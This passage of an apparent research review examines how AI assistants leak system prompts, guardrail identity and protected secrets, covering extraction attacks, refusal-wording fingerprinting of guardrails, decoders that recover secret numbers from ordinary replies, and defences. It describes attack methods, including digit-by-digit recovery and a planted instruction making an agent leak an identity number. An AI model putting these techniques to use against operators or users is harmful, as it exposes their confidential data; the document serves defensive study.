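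NEVAN shows the opposite error. The secret code makes up only about 4% of the characters in its prompt. On a similarity score, a reply that repeated everything except the code would have looked like a nearly complete leak, while one with only the code would have looked trivial. Serpa and colleagues avoided both mistakes by checking for the code alone. Other researchers could similarly mark the private parts of a prompt in advance and score only those.

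### Secrecy or publication

Companies have a commercial reason to hide their prompts. A small product may consist of a rented model and a carefully written set of instructions, so a competitor who obtains the instructions can offer much the same thing. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov point out that a copier needs only a prompt that makes the model behave similarly, not the exact wording.

The other argument for secrecy is that people who know the rules can get round them. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a prompt that allows more detailed answers in educational settings, so an attacker who has read it knows to claim an educational setting. They regard extraction as reconnaissance, because an attacker can use the recovered rules, exceptions and tool settings to plan a later attack.

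OWASP, the security non-profit, took a different view in its 2025 list of risks for applications built on language models. According to Serpa and colleagues, it warned that a system prompt "should not be considered a secret" or serve as a security control. A system prompt should not contain passwords, API keys or database connection details. This advice follows Kerckhoffs' principle, and NEVAN supports it, since most models there could not keep even one short code secret.

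Anthropic's newest models did keep the secret, so secrecy can work, but it protects only what the model is instructed to withhold and what stays on the company's servers. A company can reduce the damage from a leak by moving important checks into ordinary software. A program that checks whether an order qualifies for a refund will give the same answer whether or not the customer has read the returns policy.

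Publication also lets outsiders see how a company changes its product. Anthropic keeps past versions of its published prompts, and Willison built a tool to compare them. He found that Fable 5.1's prompt had a long new section against reproducing song lyrics, which appeared within days of news that two music publishers were suing Anthropic. The new version also dropped some rules meant to discourage users from becoming dependent on Claude. Users have a legitimate interest in such changes, which would be hard to spot from replies alone.

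However, companies publish selectively. Anthropic does not publish the prompts for Claude Code or Cowork, its tool for office work, or the blocks that the chat apps add for particular features. Claude may therefore have a rule about memory even if the published prompt contains none. xAI released Grok's prompt on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, and Grok described its instructions to JustAsk without resistance. Zheng and colleagues treat this as a design choice rather than a weakness, which seems right, since an attacker gains nothing by extracting what the company has already published.

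Publishing general rules of behaviour is a reasonable default, because this is the text that users gain most from seeing and competitors gain least. The case for publishing is weaker for a small company whose prompt is its main product, though it has to assume that a determined customer will eventually get the prompt.

### Defences

The easiest defence is to tell the model not to reveal its instructions, but this does little to prevent extraction. Zheng and colleagues tested four models with known prompts. A simple instruction lowered the average similarity between the extracted text and the real prompt from 0.72 to 0.68, though similarity rose slightly for Claude Opus 4.5. Describing the known attack tactics in the prompt and advising the model how to respond lowered the average to 0.59. Telling a model to hide a value can also reveal it, if the model avoids the value so consistently that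 an adversary can infer it.

Rewriting the prompt may help more than adding warnings. Sahu and colleagues had a reasoning model reword their system instructions once before use, and leaks became much less frequent without retraining. They also found that very small changes in the attacker's wording could affect the result, so a prompt that resists one set of requests may not resist another.

An output filter is more dependable for a short, fixed secret. Serpa and colleagues counted only exact copies of their code, so a program that blocked any reply containing it would have stopped every capture they recorded. An attacker could still try to get the code in an altered form. For a long prompt, the filter has to look for shared wording, which a translation or close paraphrase can avoid. It would also block harmless replies if the prompt included a public template, since customers may quote or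 ask about that text. Leaving the public text out of the comparison would fix this.

Other defences look at the sequence of questions. AdvGuard, built by Nayan and colleagues, first checks each question on its own. It then links questions with similar meanings and uses a classifier to detect patterns that look like extraction attempts. In tests with longer conversations, it caught every attack and wrongly flagged between 1.3% and 3.4% of harmless traffic. When the researchers tested it against two automated attacks that adapt to replies, exact leaks fell to 1% or less. It added about 33 milliseconds to each question.

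AdvGuard's false alarms would be a problem in ordinary use. If one question in a thousand belonged to an attack and AdvGuard flagged 3.4% of the rest, about 34 of every 35 flagged questions would be legitimate. AdvGuard also answers blocked questions with a standard denial, which is unhelpful to honest customers and lets an attacker recognize that a question was blocked and try a milder one.

PromptKeeper, which Nayan and colleagues describe as an earlier defence, avoids that signal. It uses the likelihood of a reply to judge whether the reply reveals the prompt. If so, it discards the reply and has the model write another with a dummy prompt in place of the real one. The attacker gets an ordinary-looking answer whose wording doesn't show that a check failed. The operator needs access to the model's probabilities, and the time taken to generate a second reply remains a possible side channel.

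## Refusals: what a stock answer tells about the filter behind it

A login page that shows "wrong password" also reveals that the account exists. Someone with a million email addresses can enter each one with a made-up password and discard those that bring up "no such user", leaving a list of the site's customers. Many websites therefore show the same message for both mistakes, such as "Incorrect email or password", so that it doesn't reveal whether the account exists.

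A login page that shows the same error message for an unknown address and a wrong password is less helpful to an honest customer who has forgotten which address they signed up with. The shared message also fails to hide which addresses have accounts if the server checks the password only when it finds an account, because replies about real accounts then take slightly longer. The operator of an AI assistant has to make a similar choice between specific and uniform refusals.

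### Two layers that can refuse

When an assistant has both a guardrail and a model trained to decline harmful requests, either can refuse. If their refusals are worded differently, a user can distinguish three outcomes: an answer, a block by the guardrail and a refusal by the model. Each query then reveals at most log₂ 3 (about 1.58) bits about which layer acted. If the wording is the same, the user can only tell an answer from a refusal, so each query reveals at most one bit.

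If the guardrail and the model word their refusals differently, a user learns the guardrail's decision on every request, because a refusal by the model shows that the guardrail let the request through. If the wordings match, the user learns that decision only when the model answers, so an attacker who gets a refusal doesn't know which layer to work on or whether the last change of wording got past the guardrail. When the guardrail checks the model's answers instead of the user's requests, a recognisable block reveals that the model was willing to comply.

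Players of Gandalf, an online game run by the security company Lakera, try to extract a password from an assistant that can refuse in several ways. Each level adds a different defence. *Gandalf the Red* (Pfister, Volhejn et al., 2025) analyses 279,675 prompts that players sent in October and early November 2024. On two levels, software outside the model replaced suspicious replies with a refusal written in advance. On another, the system prompt told the model to answer suspicious requests with a sentence beginning "I believe you are trying to ask me for the password." The model could also refuse in its own words.

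Pfister and colleagues counted refusals by searching the replies for the hard-coded message and the dictated sentence. For the model's own refusals, they had to search for common phrases, such as "I apologize" and "I cannot". Matching phrases was too unreliable for a version of the game in which the assistant summarised texts, so they left that version out of part of their analysis.

In the game's general version, one of the hard-coded filters blocked any message containing "password" or "secret", and any reply containing the actual password. If a player asks a harmless question about how to protect a password and gets the hard-coded message, the player can infer that the filter reacts to a word and not to the player's intention. If a message contains neither word and the filter still blocks the reply, the reply must have contained the password. The block can therefore confirm a guess without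 displaying the password, but only if the player can tell the block from an ordinary refusal by the model.

With GPT-4o mini, this level wrongly refused only 2.4% of ordinary questions, but it refused 23.7% of harmless questions written to resemble attacks. A level with just a short instruction to keep the password secret refused none of the ordinary questions. The game can't show how much the wording of refusals helped players, because every level came with a hint about its defence.

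### How uniform refusals are

Some models' refusals are almost as repetitive as those of a hard-coded filter. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful requests to each of 16 models, counting reasoning modes separately. GPT-4o gave no reason in 92% of its refusals. Of the 144 bare refusals they examined, 72% were identical: "I'm sorry, I can't assist with that request." Two Llama 3.1 models also relied heavily on one or two stock sentences.

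According to *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's Model Spec said that a refusal should typically be a single sentence with a brief apology and a statement that the assistant can't help. The researchers tested 16 models against this rule and found that GPT models generally followed it, but Claude models did poorly because many of their refusals were long and included comments that could seem judgemental.

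Newer models usually give a reason for refusing. GPT-5.3 gave one in 159 of its 175 refusals, and Claude Opus 4.6 in 164 of 171. Most of these explained that the request was harmful, illegal or otherwise wrong. Apologies have nearly disappeared from OpenAI's refusals, falling from 94% of them with GPT-4o to 4% with GPT-5.3. Li and colleagues describe the newer refusals as more varied in meaning.

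This variety probably makes a guardrail easier to notice. An operator using GPT-4o could have the guardrail reply with the model's usual refusal, and users would struggle to tell the two apart. With GPT-5.3, a sentence that recurs word for word after unrelated requests would stand out. The distinction is even plainer on some services, where a safety filter returns an error code and the model writes nothing. This happened with 58 of the 3,200 requests that Li and colleagues sent, including 38 to Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.20.

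Refusal wording can mislead a guardrail as well as identify it. Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) found in *When Refusal Looks Safe* that some guard models treat refusal wording as evidence that a harmful reply is safe.

### Who produced the refusals

A fixed refusal message is useful to anyone testing a guardrail, because it shows which refusals the guardrail produced. In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) put WildGuard, an openly available text-only guardrail, in front of two models that accept both text and images. When WildGuard blocked a request, their software returned a fixed sentence without sending the request to the model. They counted blocks by finding replies that matched this sentence exactly. Looser matching could have counted some of the model's own refusals as blocks. A separate model then identified refusals among the remaining replies.

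They ran the test in three ways, with 100 harmful prompts for each combination of model and disguise:

| What the guardrail read | Blocks by the guardrail | Refusals by the model | Guardrail's share of refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| A harmless placeholder, with the request in an image | 0 | All | 0% |
| The disguised request that the attacker sent | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
| The original request, without the disguise | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

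In the first test, the guardrail did not receive the request, so every refusal came from the model. In the second, the attacker had rewritten the request as a programming or logic exercise. The guardrail detected some of these, and the model refused others that got past it. In the third, the guardrail received the plain request behind the exercise. A guardrail in a working product would not have this, because the attacker rewrites the request to hide its plain form. Zhang and colleagues included this test because some evaluation software makes it easy to give the guardrail the wrong text by accident.

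The second test also shows how much a distinctive message can reveal. In one combination, the guardrail blocked 28 prompts, the model refused 34, and the other 38 got through without a refusal. A user who can tell the three outcomes apart gains an average of 1.57 bits of information per prompt, close to the maximum for three outcomes. If the guardrail's blocks look the same as the model's refusals, the user gains only 0.96 bits.

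A total count of refusals can hide a guardrail that does nothing. When harmful requests were shown as images, one model refused 100 out of 100 behind a guardrail that could read images, and the guardrail produced 99 of those refusals. Behind a guardrail that could not read images, the same model refused 91 out of 100, and the guardrail produced none of them. Zhang and colleagues then gave two text-only guardrails 300 images, including harmless ones, and neither blocked any. Because the guardrails' decision never varied, it revealed nothing about the images and gave no protection.

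The consequences are clearer with Pixtral, one of the models tested, which answers such requests when it has no guardrail. The guardrail that could read images reduced the attack success rate from 60% to 2%. With the two text-only guardrails, the rates were 59% and 61%.

The guardrail's share is the proportion of refusals that came from the guardrail. It doesn't measure how much harm the guardrail prevented, because the model would have refused some of the blocked prompts anyway. In the second test, adding the guardrail lowered the success rate of attacks by 9 to 20 percentage points, a statistically significant reduction in three of the four combinations. Zhang and colleagues devised the analysis after collecting their first data, but then wrote down their predictions and confirmed them on 20 new combinations.

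### Telling the layers apart from outside

Zhang and colleagues could use exact matching because they ran the guardrail and knew its message. An outsider has to infer which layer refused. *Behind the Refusal* (Hackett and Garraghan, 2026) presents a way for security testers to do this without inside knowledge of the system. According to Zhang and colleagues, the method used web status codes, response times and language style to distinguish guardrail blocks from model refusals, with an F1 score of 0.98. An F1 score combines the share of flagged cases that are correct with the share of true cases found, and 1 is perfect.

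*Behind the Refusal* (2026), a research summary by the security company Mindgard, reports that 40 prompts were enough to detect a guardrail with 100% accuracy across 162 configurations, with no false alarms on systems without one. The method also identifies which categories of content the guardrail screens for.

Giving both layers the same refusal wording removes only one of these clues. The operator also has to return the same status code and even out the response times, which makes honest users wait for blocks that could have been immediate. An eavesdropper who can't read the reply may still recognise a stock refusal from its packet sizes, as with the encrypted chats.

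Even a refusal that looks the same on the screen can contain traces of the answer it replaced. *HE-Guardrail* (2026) describes a case involving homomorphic encryption, which lets a server compute on data it cannot read. The server represents each token as a list of numbers, with a 1 in that token's position in the vocabulary and 0 everywhere else. It then mixes the model's token Y with the refusal token R:

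output = g × Y + (1 − g) × R

The guardrail's decision, g, is 1 to accept the request and 0 to reject it. The server cannot read g, so it cannot choose one token and discard the other. If g is 0.01 instead of exactly 0, the customer decrypts a list with 0.99 at the refusal token and 0.01 at the model's original token. The customer's software displays the refusal because 0.99 is the largest number, but anyone who inspects the list can see the original token. The proposed fix adds random noise larger than 0.01 to the list, which hides the original token without changing the displayed word.

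Repeated queries can reveal more than the presence of a guardrail. *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-engineering Attack* (2025) shows that an adversary can use them to closely approximate the guardrail's rules, and suggests withholding or blurring the replies to suspicious requests.

### Identifying the guardrail

An adversary who knows which guardrail an assistant uses can download a copy, if it is openly available, and prepare attacks on it in private. *Peering Behind the Shield* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduced AP-Test, which identifies a guardrail without using the wording of its refusals. It works because different guardrails make different mistakes. The researchers take harmless questions and add text that makes one guardrail flag them as unsafe, while others should still accept them. They send these prompts to the assistant and count the refusals.

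In one experiment, an assistant using LlamaGuard3 refused 66% of the prompts designed for that guardrail. Assistants using three other guardrails refused at most 4%. AP-Test converts such results into a score:

score = (min(r, t) / t)²

Here r is the assistant's refusal rate, and t is the rate at which the suspected guardrail flags the same prompts when tested alone. A score above 0.5 counts as a match. If the guardrail flags 80% of the prompts and the assistant refuses 60%, the score is 0.56, which is narrowly a match. If the assistant refuses only 4%, the score falls to 0.0025.

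Yang and colleagues tested for four open guardrails: WildGuard and three versions of LlamaGuard. For each of two models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, they built 11 assistants, one without a guardrail and ten with a different guardrail each. AP-Test was right every time, whether the guardrail checked the user's message or the model's answer. It was also right for all 36 assistants in a further test, most of which had both an input and an output guardrail.

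When the guardrails checked the model's answers, the prompts for LlamaGuard2 scored 0.44 on an assistant using LlamaGuard3, not far below the threshold. AP-Test also matched the original LlamaGuard to two Aegis guardrails, with scores of 1.00 and 0.81. Yang and colleagues count this as correct because Aegis is a modified version of LlamaGuard, but a match may therefore identify a family of guardrails rather than the exact product.

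The method requires a copy of the suspected guardrail, so it can identify a company's private guardrail only if that is a modified version of an open one. Yang and colleagues leave filters based on fixed rules to future work. They built all the assistants they tested, so the perfect accuracy does not directly apply to commercial services, which may limit or monitor unusual queries. Under these conditions, making refusals uniform would not hide the guardrail, because AP-Test relies only on whether the assistant refused. A guardrail's owner could use the same method to find out whether others are using it without permission.

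### How much to explain

An honest user often needs a reason for a refusal. A nurse who asks about a dangerous dose and gets "I can't assist with that request" can't tell whether to rephrase the question, mention their job or look elsewhere. Li and colleagues cite earlier research in which people found brief refusals more frustrating and less useful than replies that gave a reason or offered an alternative.

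An attacker also learns more about the rule when a refusal includes a reason. LlamaGuard3 sorts harmful content into 14 categories, so naming the category could add up to log₂ 14, or 3.8 bits, to a bare refusal. In practice it often adds much less, because someone who asks for malware learns almost nothing from being told that the assistant refused because malware is harmful. Explanations are most informative when the refusal is surprising, for instance when a filter has misclassified a harmless question, but honest users also need them most in those cases.

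A guardrail's category code is stronger evidence of the rule behind a refusal than a model's explanation. The code comes directly from the rule the guardrail applied, while the model may give a plausible ethical reason that played little part in its decision. If the model is explaining a block by a separate guardrail, it may not have access to the rule.

Auditors need more detail about a refusal than users do. An auditor who doesn't know which layer refused can't detect the failure that Zhang and colleagues found, where the model's own refusals hid a guardrail that did nothing. The operator can record this detail without showing it to the user. In the parcel example, the shop's software can privately log the policy category that comes with a filtered reply. Websites can likewise log the real cause of a failed login on the server while showing the visitor the same message whatever the cause.

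For most assistants, the best compromise is probably to give a short reason based on the published policy, in the same style whichever layer refused. "I can't give doses for this medicine" helps the nurse without revealing a trigger word, a threshold or the name of the filter. A uniform refusal makes more sense when the rule protects a secret, as in Gandalf.

Operators can also limit the number of attempts. Pfister and colleagues examined successful attacks that had got past every individual defence in the game. They calculated that, with the combined defence, ending a session after three flagged messages would have stopped 75% of these attacks, because most players had triggered a defence several times before succeeding.

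How much a limit on refusals per session would inconvenience honest users depends on what they ask. With GPT-4o mini, the combined defence wrongly refused 2.2% of ordinary questions and 32.2% of harmless questions written to resemble attacks. If refusals are independent, a limit of three would end about 0.1% of ten-message sessions made up of ordinary questions, but two-thirds of those made up of questions that resemble attacks. The limit can also leak information. If only the guardrail's blocks count towards it, the user can work out from when the session ends how many of the earlier refusals came from the guardrail, even if every refusal had the same wording.

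## Confidentiality instructions: how avoiding a secret can reveal it

A model can refuse every request for a secret and still reveal it in its answers to other questions. When an operator tells a model to keep a number secret, the model may stop writing that number even where it would normally turn up by chance, such as in a list of random numbers. This avoidance, called suppression, lets an observer who collects enough lists work out which number is missing.

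### The missing digit

Suppose a system prompt contains a secret digit, 7, and an instruction never to reveal it. A user asks for some random digits. The model never writes 7 and picks evenly among the other nine. The first digit in the reply rules out one candidate in ten, which leaks log₂(10/9), or 0.15 bits, and later digits rule out more. The chance that a particular harmless digit has not appeared after n picks is (8/9)ⁿ, so the average number of harmless digits still unseen is:

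9 × (8/9)ⁿ

Suppose a model writes random digits but avoids one secret digit, picking evenly among the other nine. After 20 digits, an average of about 0.85 of those nine have not yet appeared, and an adversary who guesses at random among the missing digits is right about 65% of the time. After 50 digits the average is about 0.025, so the missing digit is almost certainly the secret. A model that picked evenly among all ten digits would leak nothing, but it would have to write the secret about one time in ten.

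Real models do not pick evenly. Jang, Kim and Lee (*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, 2026) asked GPT-4o for a random number 200 times for each range. Between 1 and 10, it chose 7 in 97% of replies. Between 1 and 100, it chose 42 in 78% of replies, and when the prompt ruled out 42, it chose 37 52% of the time.

How much a model leaks by avoiding a secret number depends on how often it normally picks that number. If a model normally answers 42 in 78% of its replies, five replies in a row without it would occur by chance only about once in 2,000 times. Avoiding a number that the model never picks doesn't change its replies. In the extreme case, a model always answers 7 unless 7 is the secret, and then always answers 3. One reply then reveals whether the secret is 7, but if it isn't, an adversary can't learn which of the other nine digits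 it is, however many replies they collect.

Enigma had a similar weakness, since it never enciphered a letter as itself. The closest parallel is an Italian test message for which the operator had apparently pressed L over and over. Mavis Lever, a codebreaker at Bletchley Park, noticed that the enciphered text contained no L. According to *The Enigma*, a set of university lecture notes, her observation was an essential step in working out the wiring of newly introduced rotors. The parallel is only partial, because Enigma's wiring ruled out the letter entirely, while most models only write a protected number less often than they otherwise would. The two main studies of AI models described below don't mention Enigma.

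### Recovering numbers from ordinary replies

*Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2026) tested eight proprietary models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Each model's system prompt contained a random number and an instruction to keep it completely private. The researchers first asked for the number directly, using five requests and four secrets for each model. All 160 attempts failed, and some models denied having a secret.

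Fairoze and colleagues then sent 18 ordinary requests, such as listing 20 random numbers, writing a recipe or inventing the score of a basketball game. They trained decoders, mostly small language models, to predict the secret's digits from the replies. An attacker can produce the training data without access to any victim by writing system prompts with made-up secrets and recording how the model replies. They used 1,000 secrets of each length, with ten replies to each request, and kept a tenth of the secrets for testing.

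The decoders recovered every two-digit secret in the test from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For four-digit secrets, the best attack got the whole number right 82% of the time for Opus and 44% for Gemini, against 0.01% by chance. For eight-digit secrets, it got 41% of Gemini's individual digits right, against 10% by chance. GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast leaked much less, with no detectable leakage at four digits or more.

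These are best-case figures, because the researchers chose the request and decoder that worked best for each model and secret length. Every two-digit secret in the test had also appeared in the decoder's training data, though a real attacker could likewise train a decoder on all 100 possibilities. The four-digit result for Opus is more impressive, because the researchers kept the test numbers out of that decoder's training data.

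An attacker can recover a secret four-digit number one digit at a time. The attacker asks for 100 random four-digit numbers and infers the first digit, then asks for numbers that begin with that digit to infer the second, and so on. A number missing from the first list means very little, because thousands of others are missing too. But once the attacker knows three digits, only ten numbers fit, so a missing one is easy to spot. Guessing a cached prompt token by token saves work for the same reason. This method raised the recovery rate on Opus from 44% to 82%, but did worse than fixed requests on Gemini.

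The decoders must have used more than which numbers were missing. Ten lists of 20 two-digit numbers contain 200 numbers. If a model picked them evenly from the 99 harmless values, about 13 of those values would still be missing by chance, so a decoder could not identify the secret from the missing numbers alone. A trained decoder can also learn what a particular model's lists normally look like and how each secret changes them.

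The decoder always recovered the first digit of Gemini's eight-digit secrets. Avoiding the whole number doesn't explain this either, because almost any eight-digit number is missing from a short list, secret or not. The secret must also have affected how Gemini started the other numbers it listed.

Some replies leaked a secret number through their meaning or length. Fairoze and colleagues gave models a one-digit secret, sent them 178 requests written by real users, and deleted every digit from the replies. A decoder that used the meaning of the remaining text identified Opus's secret 61% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. Another that used the length of the reply identified GPT-5.4's secret 41% of the time. When the researchers retrained the decoders with the secrets shuffled, accuracy fell to about chance, so the decoders had not simply found a flaw in the test.

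### Evidence that suppression causes the leak

If suppression is responsible, protecting a number should make it easier to recover than other numbers in the same prompt. Fairoze and colleagues tested this by adding three unprotected two-digit numbers. The decoder picked out the protected number 54% of the time for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 49% for GPT-5.4 and 38% for Claude Opus 4.6. It picked an unprotected one no more than 1.5% of the time, against 1% by chance. (Here the decoder had never seen the test secrets in training, which helps explain why it did not reach 100%.)

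Opus also wrote the protected number in its lists roughly two to eleven times less often than the unprotected ones, depending on the version of the test, and Gemini never wrote it. This is good evidence that the models avoided the number because it was protected, since the unprotected numbers were also in the prompt and the models did not avoid them to a similar degree. When the secret was one line in a personal memory file, among six other numbers, recovery fell to 3% for Opus and 1% for GPT-5.4 but stayed at 60% for Gemini.

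Fairoze and colleagues also compared suppression across models, using this measure:

suppression = 1 − (rate at which the model writes the secret / rate expected by chance)

A suppression score of 1 means the model never writes the secret, and 0 means it does so as often as expected by chance. Opus scored 0.63, so it wrote a two-digit secret about 0.37% of the time, compared with 1% by chance. The eight models ranked in nearly the same order by suppression as by leakage, with a correlation of 0.95.

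That figure is weaker evidence than it looks because it mostly reflects a gap between models that suppress and leak a lot and models that do little of either. Among the three leaky models, the correlation was 0.50, which is no evidence of a relationship with only three data points. GPT-5.4 suppressed more than Opus, at 0.69, but leaked less. Suppression may be needed for a large leak of this kind, but it does not determine the leak's size.

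The researchers also followed one open model, OLMo-3-32B-Think, through its training. With no leak, the decoder would have 6.64 bits of uncertainty about a two-digit secret. Its uncertainty was already down to 2.91 bits at the start of instruction training, and fell to 1.37 bits by the end. Instruction training therefore seems to increase the leak, but most of the leak was there before it began.

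### Stronger instructions can leak more

Fairoze and colleagues reworded the instruction to see whether the wording mattered. One version was a single line containing the secret and an instruction to keep it private. Another was a long "confidentiality policy" that forbade the model to output, paraphrase, encode or confirm the protected value. The memory file listed the secret as an account PIN and included an instruction to treat everything in the file as confidential. The table shows the share of digits that the decoder got right for two-digit secrets, compared with 0.1 for guessing.

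| Model | Long policy | Default instruction | One line | Memory file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.643 | 0.433 | 0.054 | 0.045 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.618 | 0.420 | 0.170 | 0.083 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.256 | 0.113 | 0.013 | 0.034 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.296 | 0.231 | 0.241 | 0.071 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.683 | 0.703 | 0.695 | 0.656 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.058 | 0.051 | 0.046 | 0.040 |

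For Opus, the most forceful wording made the secret roughly twelve times easier to read than the one-line version did. Gemini 3.1 Pro showed no such trend, because it avoided the secret almost completely under every wording.

A low score might mean that the secret leaked in a form the decoder could not detect, because Fairoze and colleagues trained each decoder only on the default instruction and tested it on just ten secrets. However, when they measured suppression directly, without a decoder, they found almost none in Opus under the casual wordings. The limited training and testing cannot explain the high scores. The decoder did better on the long policy than on the default instruction, which suggests that the policy strengthened the signal.

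Asking less firmly is not a reliable fix, because a weaker instruction does not help with Gemini 3.1 Pro and may make a model more willing to answer a direct request. Operators can still expect the long policy to protect the secret from people who ask for it, but not from people who study the model's lists.

### What the attacker needs

The attacker must know which model the assistant uses, how long the secret is and roughly what kind of value it is. The operator must also have named a specific value to protect, because a general instruction to be discreet gives the model no particular number to avoid. The experiments used random numbers, but real PINs are often dates or other memorable patterns, which could make them easier or harder to recover.

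Training the decoder takes many queries. For two-digit secrets on Opus, 4,000 queries were enough, and Fairoze and colleagues put the cost at $54, or $134 for the full 10,000. The digit-by-digit attack on four-digit secrets took 200,000 queries and cost about $5,000. The attacker sends these queries to the public model rather than to the victim's assistant, so a limit on messages per customer does not prevent them. The same decoder works against anyone who uses that model. The digit-by-digit attack sends the victim's assistant only one ordinary-looking request for each digit.

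Personal information can leak in the same way as numbers. In another experiment, Fairoze and colleagues gave Opus a selection of personal memories about an invented user and had it write routine texts. They then used a decoder to infer whether a particular memory had been in the prompt. It detected 64% of the memories that were there and wrongly reported 32% of those that were not. In one case, it detected from an email that the user had read two books about adoption, though the email never mentioned the books. The experiment covered only one user's profile, and the error rate is high, but a search for the memory's wording would have found nothing in that email. The researchers also showed that an attacker could plant hidden instructions to make an AI agent leak a longer identity number.

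### Secret words in stories

Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, gave models a secret word, told them not to mention it or hint at it, and asked for a short story. A second copy of the model then read two stories and tried to pick the one written with a given secret. The secret word never appeared in any story, but for five of the seven models, the second copy still picked correctly more often than the 50% expected by chance.

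The stories often described the secret without naming it. Opus 4.6, given the secret word "lighthouse", wrote about an old man who climbs a spiral staircase to polish a great lens. Sonnet 4.6 had "violin" and described a slender stringed instrument and its bow. In a harder test, the second model had 20 guesses at the word and no list of candidates. It named Opus's word in 14 of 30 trials.

Holtzman and West then strengthened the instruction by telling the model to write about something completely unrelated and to avoid any theme, image or wording associated with the secret.

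| Model | Right story, "do not reveal" | Right story, "actively hide" | "Actively hide" with answers reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79.3% | 26.7% | 73.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.1% | 25.0% | 75.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.6% | 47.5% | 52.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.5% | 26.0% | 74.0% |
| Grok 4 | 63.9% | 30.3% | 69.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.6% | 21.0% | 79.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.9% | 8.8% | 91.2% |

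Under the stronger instruction, most models wrote about things so unlike the secret that the reader usually picked the wrong story. With "patience" as its secret, Opus wrote about a furious man who smashes plates and drives at ninety miles an hour. An adversary who knows the model is avoiding the word can reverse the reader's choice and usually be right.

The change was largest for GPT-5.4, where the stronger instruction lowered accuracy from 41.9% to 8.8%. If errors are equally likely in both directions, this increased the leak from a barely detectable 0.02 bits or so per comparison to about 0.57, the largest in the table. DeepSeek's result under the same instruction was too close to 50% to distinguish from guessing.

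The stronger instruction did help against an adversary with no candidate words in mind. The reader named the exact word in 45 of 210 trials under the ordinary instruction, but in only 2 of 210 under the stronger one. A story about smashed plates does little to suggest the word "patience", though it can help confirm the word for someone who already suspects it. An operator choosing between the two instructions would need to know which kind of adversary to expect.

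The evidence for each model comes from only 15 stories, one for each secret word. These form 105 pairs, and presenting each pair in both orders and asking about each word gives the 420 comparisons behind most of these percentages. Because the comparisons reuse the same stories, the results are less certain than 420 independent comparisons would be. But Holtzman and West repeated the ordinary test with 15 randomly chosen nouns, and Llama, Opus, DeepSeek and Sonnet again scored above chance, at 60% to 70%.

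A better reader can also identify more of the secrets. Opus matched DeepSeek's stories to their secrets 87% of the time, compared with 78% when DeepSeek read its own. The scores in the table are therefore not an upper limit on how much the stories reveal.

The ordinary secrecy instruction reduced the leak in stories, unlike the long policy in the number experiments. When the prompt said only "Your word is 'violin'", four of the five main models gave the word away 97% to 100% of the time. Telling them not to reveal it lowered this by 20 to 27 percentage points for three models and by 57 for GPT-5.4. Opus gave the word away 78% of the time with or without the instruction. A model tends to write about a word in its prompt, so some avoidance brings the story closer to what it would have written without the word, but too much makes the story avoid the word's subject more than it otherwise would.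 In a list of random numbers, a model that ignored the secret would already write what it would have written without it, so avoidance can only create a signal.

### Why models find it hard to ignore a secret

A model has to process a secret to avoid it, and the secret can then influence its other choices. Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, looked for forbidden concepts in the internal activity of Llama 3.1 8B, excluding replies that used the concept openly. A simple classifier could detect a concept much more easily when the prompt forbade it than when the prompt never mentioned it. The same was true when the prompt described the concept without naming it. The replies were also closer in meaning to the forbidden concept.

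In *Don't Think of the White Bear*, Mann, Saxena and Tandon (2025) found that telling a model not to mention something can make it more likely to do so, especially after a long distracting passage. The title refers to a psychology experiment in which people told not to think of a white bear found it hard to stop. The comparison with human thought is loose, and a simpler explanation is that the instruction puts the forbidden word into the text from which the model predicts its reply.

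This would also explain a difference between small and large models. In Holtzman and West's tests, Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters did not detectably leak the secret word, while one with 70 billion leaked it 84% of the time. Larger models make more use of their instructions, including the part that contains the secret.

### The same joke for every secret

Short jokes leaked almost nothing. When Holtzman and West asked the models for a joke instead of a story, the reader's accuracy stayed between 46% and 55%. Opus told the same stock joke, about scientists not trusting atoms because they "make up everything", for 11 of its 15 secrets, so no one could tell from it whether the secret was "violin", "justice" or "freedom".

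Boilerplate protected the secret when models told short jokes. If a model tells the same joke whatever the secret is, the joke meets Shannon's condition for leaking nothing. A stock joke requires only one choice, which the model's habits have nearly settled in advance, while a story requires hundreds of choices about setting, characters and events, and the secret can influence any of them. For some models, longer jokes with several paragraphs of setup leaked about as much as stories. Five-paragraph essays, which have a fixed structure, showed a clear leak only for Llama.

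The protection was not quite complete. For the other four secrets, Opus told a joke about a librarian and books on paranoia, which it also told in all 15 trials without a secret. So the atoms joke appeared only when the prompt contained a secret word. Someone who knew this pattern could infer from the atoms joke that there was a secret, but not which of the 11 it was. The second model lacked this information, which may be why it detected nothing.

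A stock reply can help reveal a secret if the model avoids that reply when it would name the secret. Under the stronger hiding instruction, Sonnet set 10 or 11 of its 15 stories in a lighthouse, even though the secret varied. When the secret was "lighthouse", it set the story in a hospital waiting room. The lighthouse setting therefore protected most of the other secrets, but a story set elsewhere left only four or five candidates, including "lighthouse".

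American government agencies face the same problem when someone asks whether the police have investigated a particular person. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Privacy "Glomarization"* (1986) advises agencies to "neither confirm nor deny" that such records exist, even when there are none. If an agency answers "no records" to nine requests and refuses to confirm or deny on the tenth, the tenth reply reveals that there are records.

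This limits how much an AI assistant can rely on stock replies. A customer who asks for a joke may be happy with an old one, but a customer who asks for a story about their daughter's birthday will not accept a stock story. The more a reply has to suit the request, the more choices the model has to make while the secret is in its context.

### Keeping the secret out of the prompt

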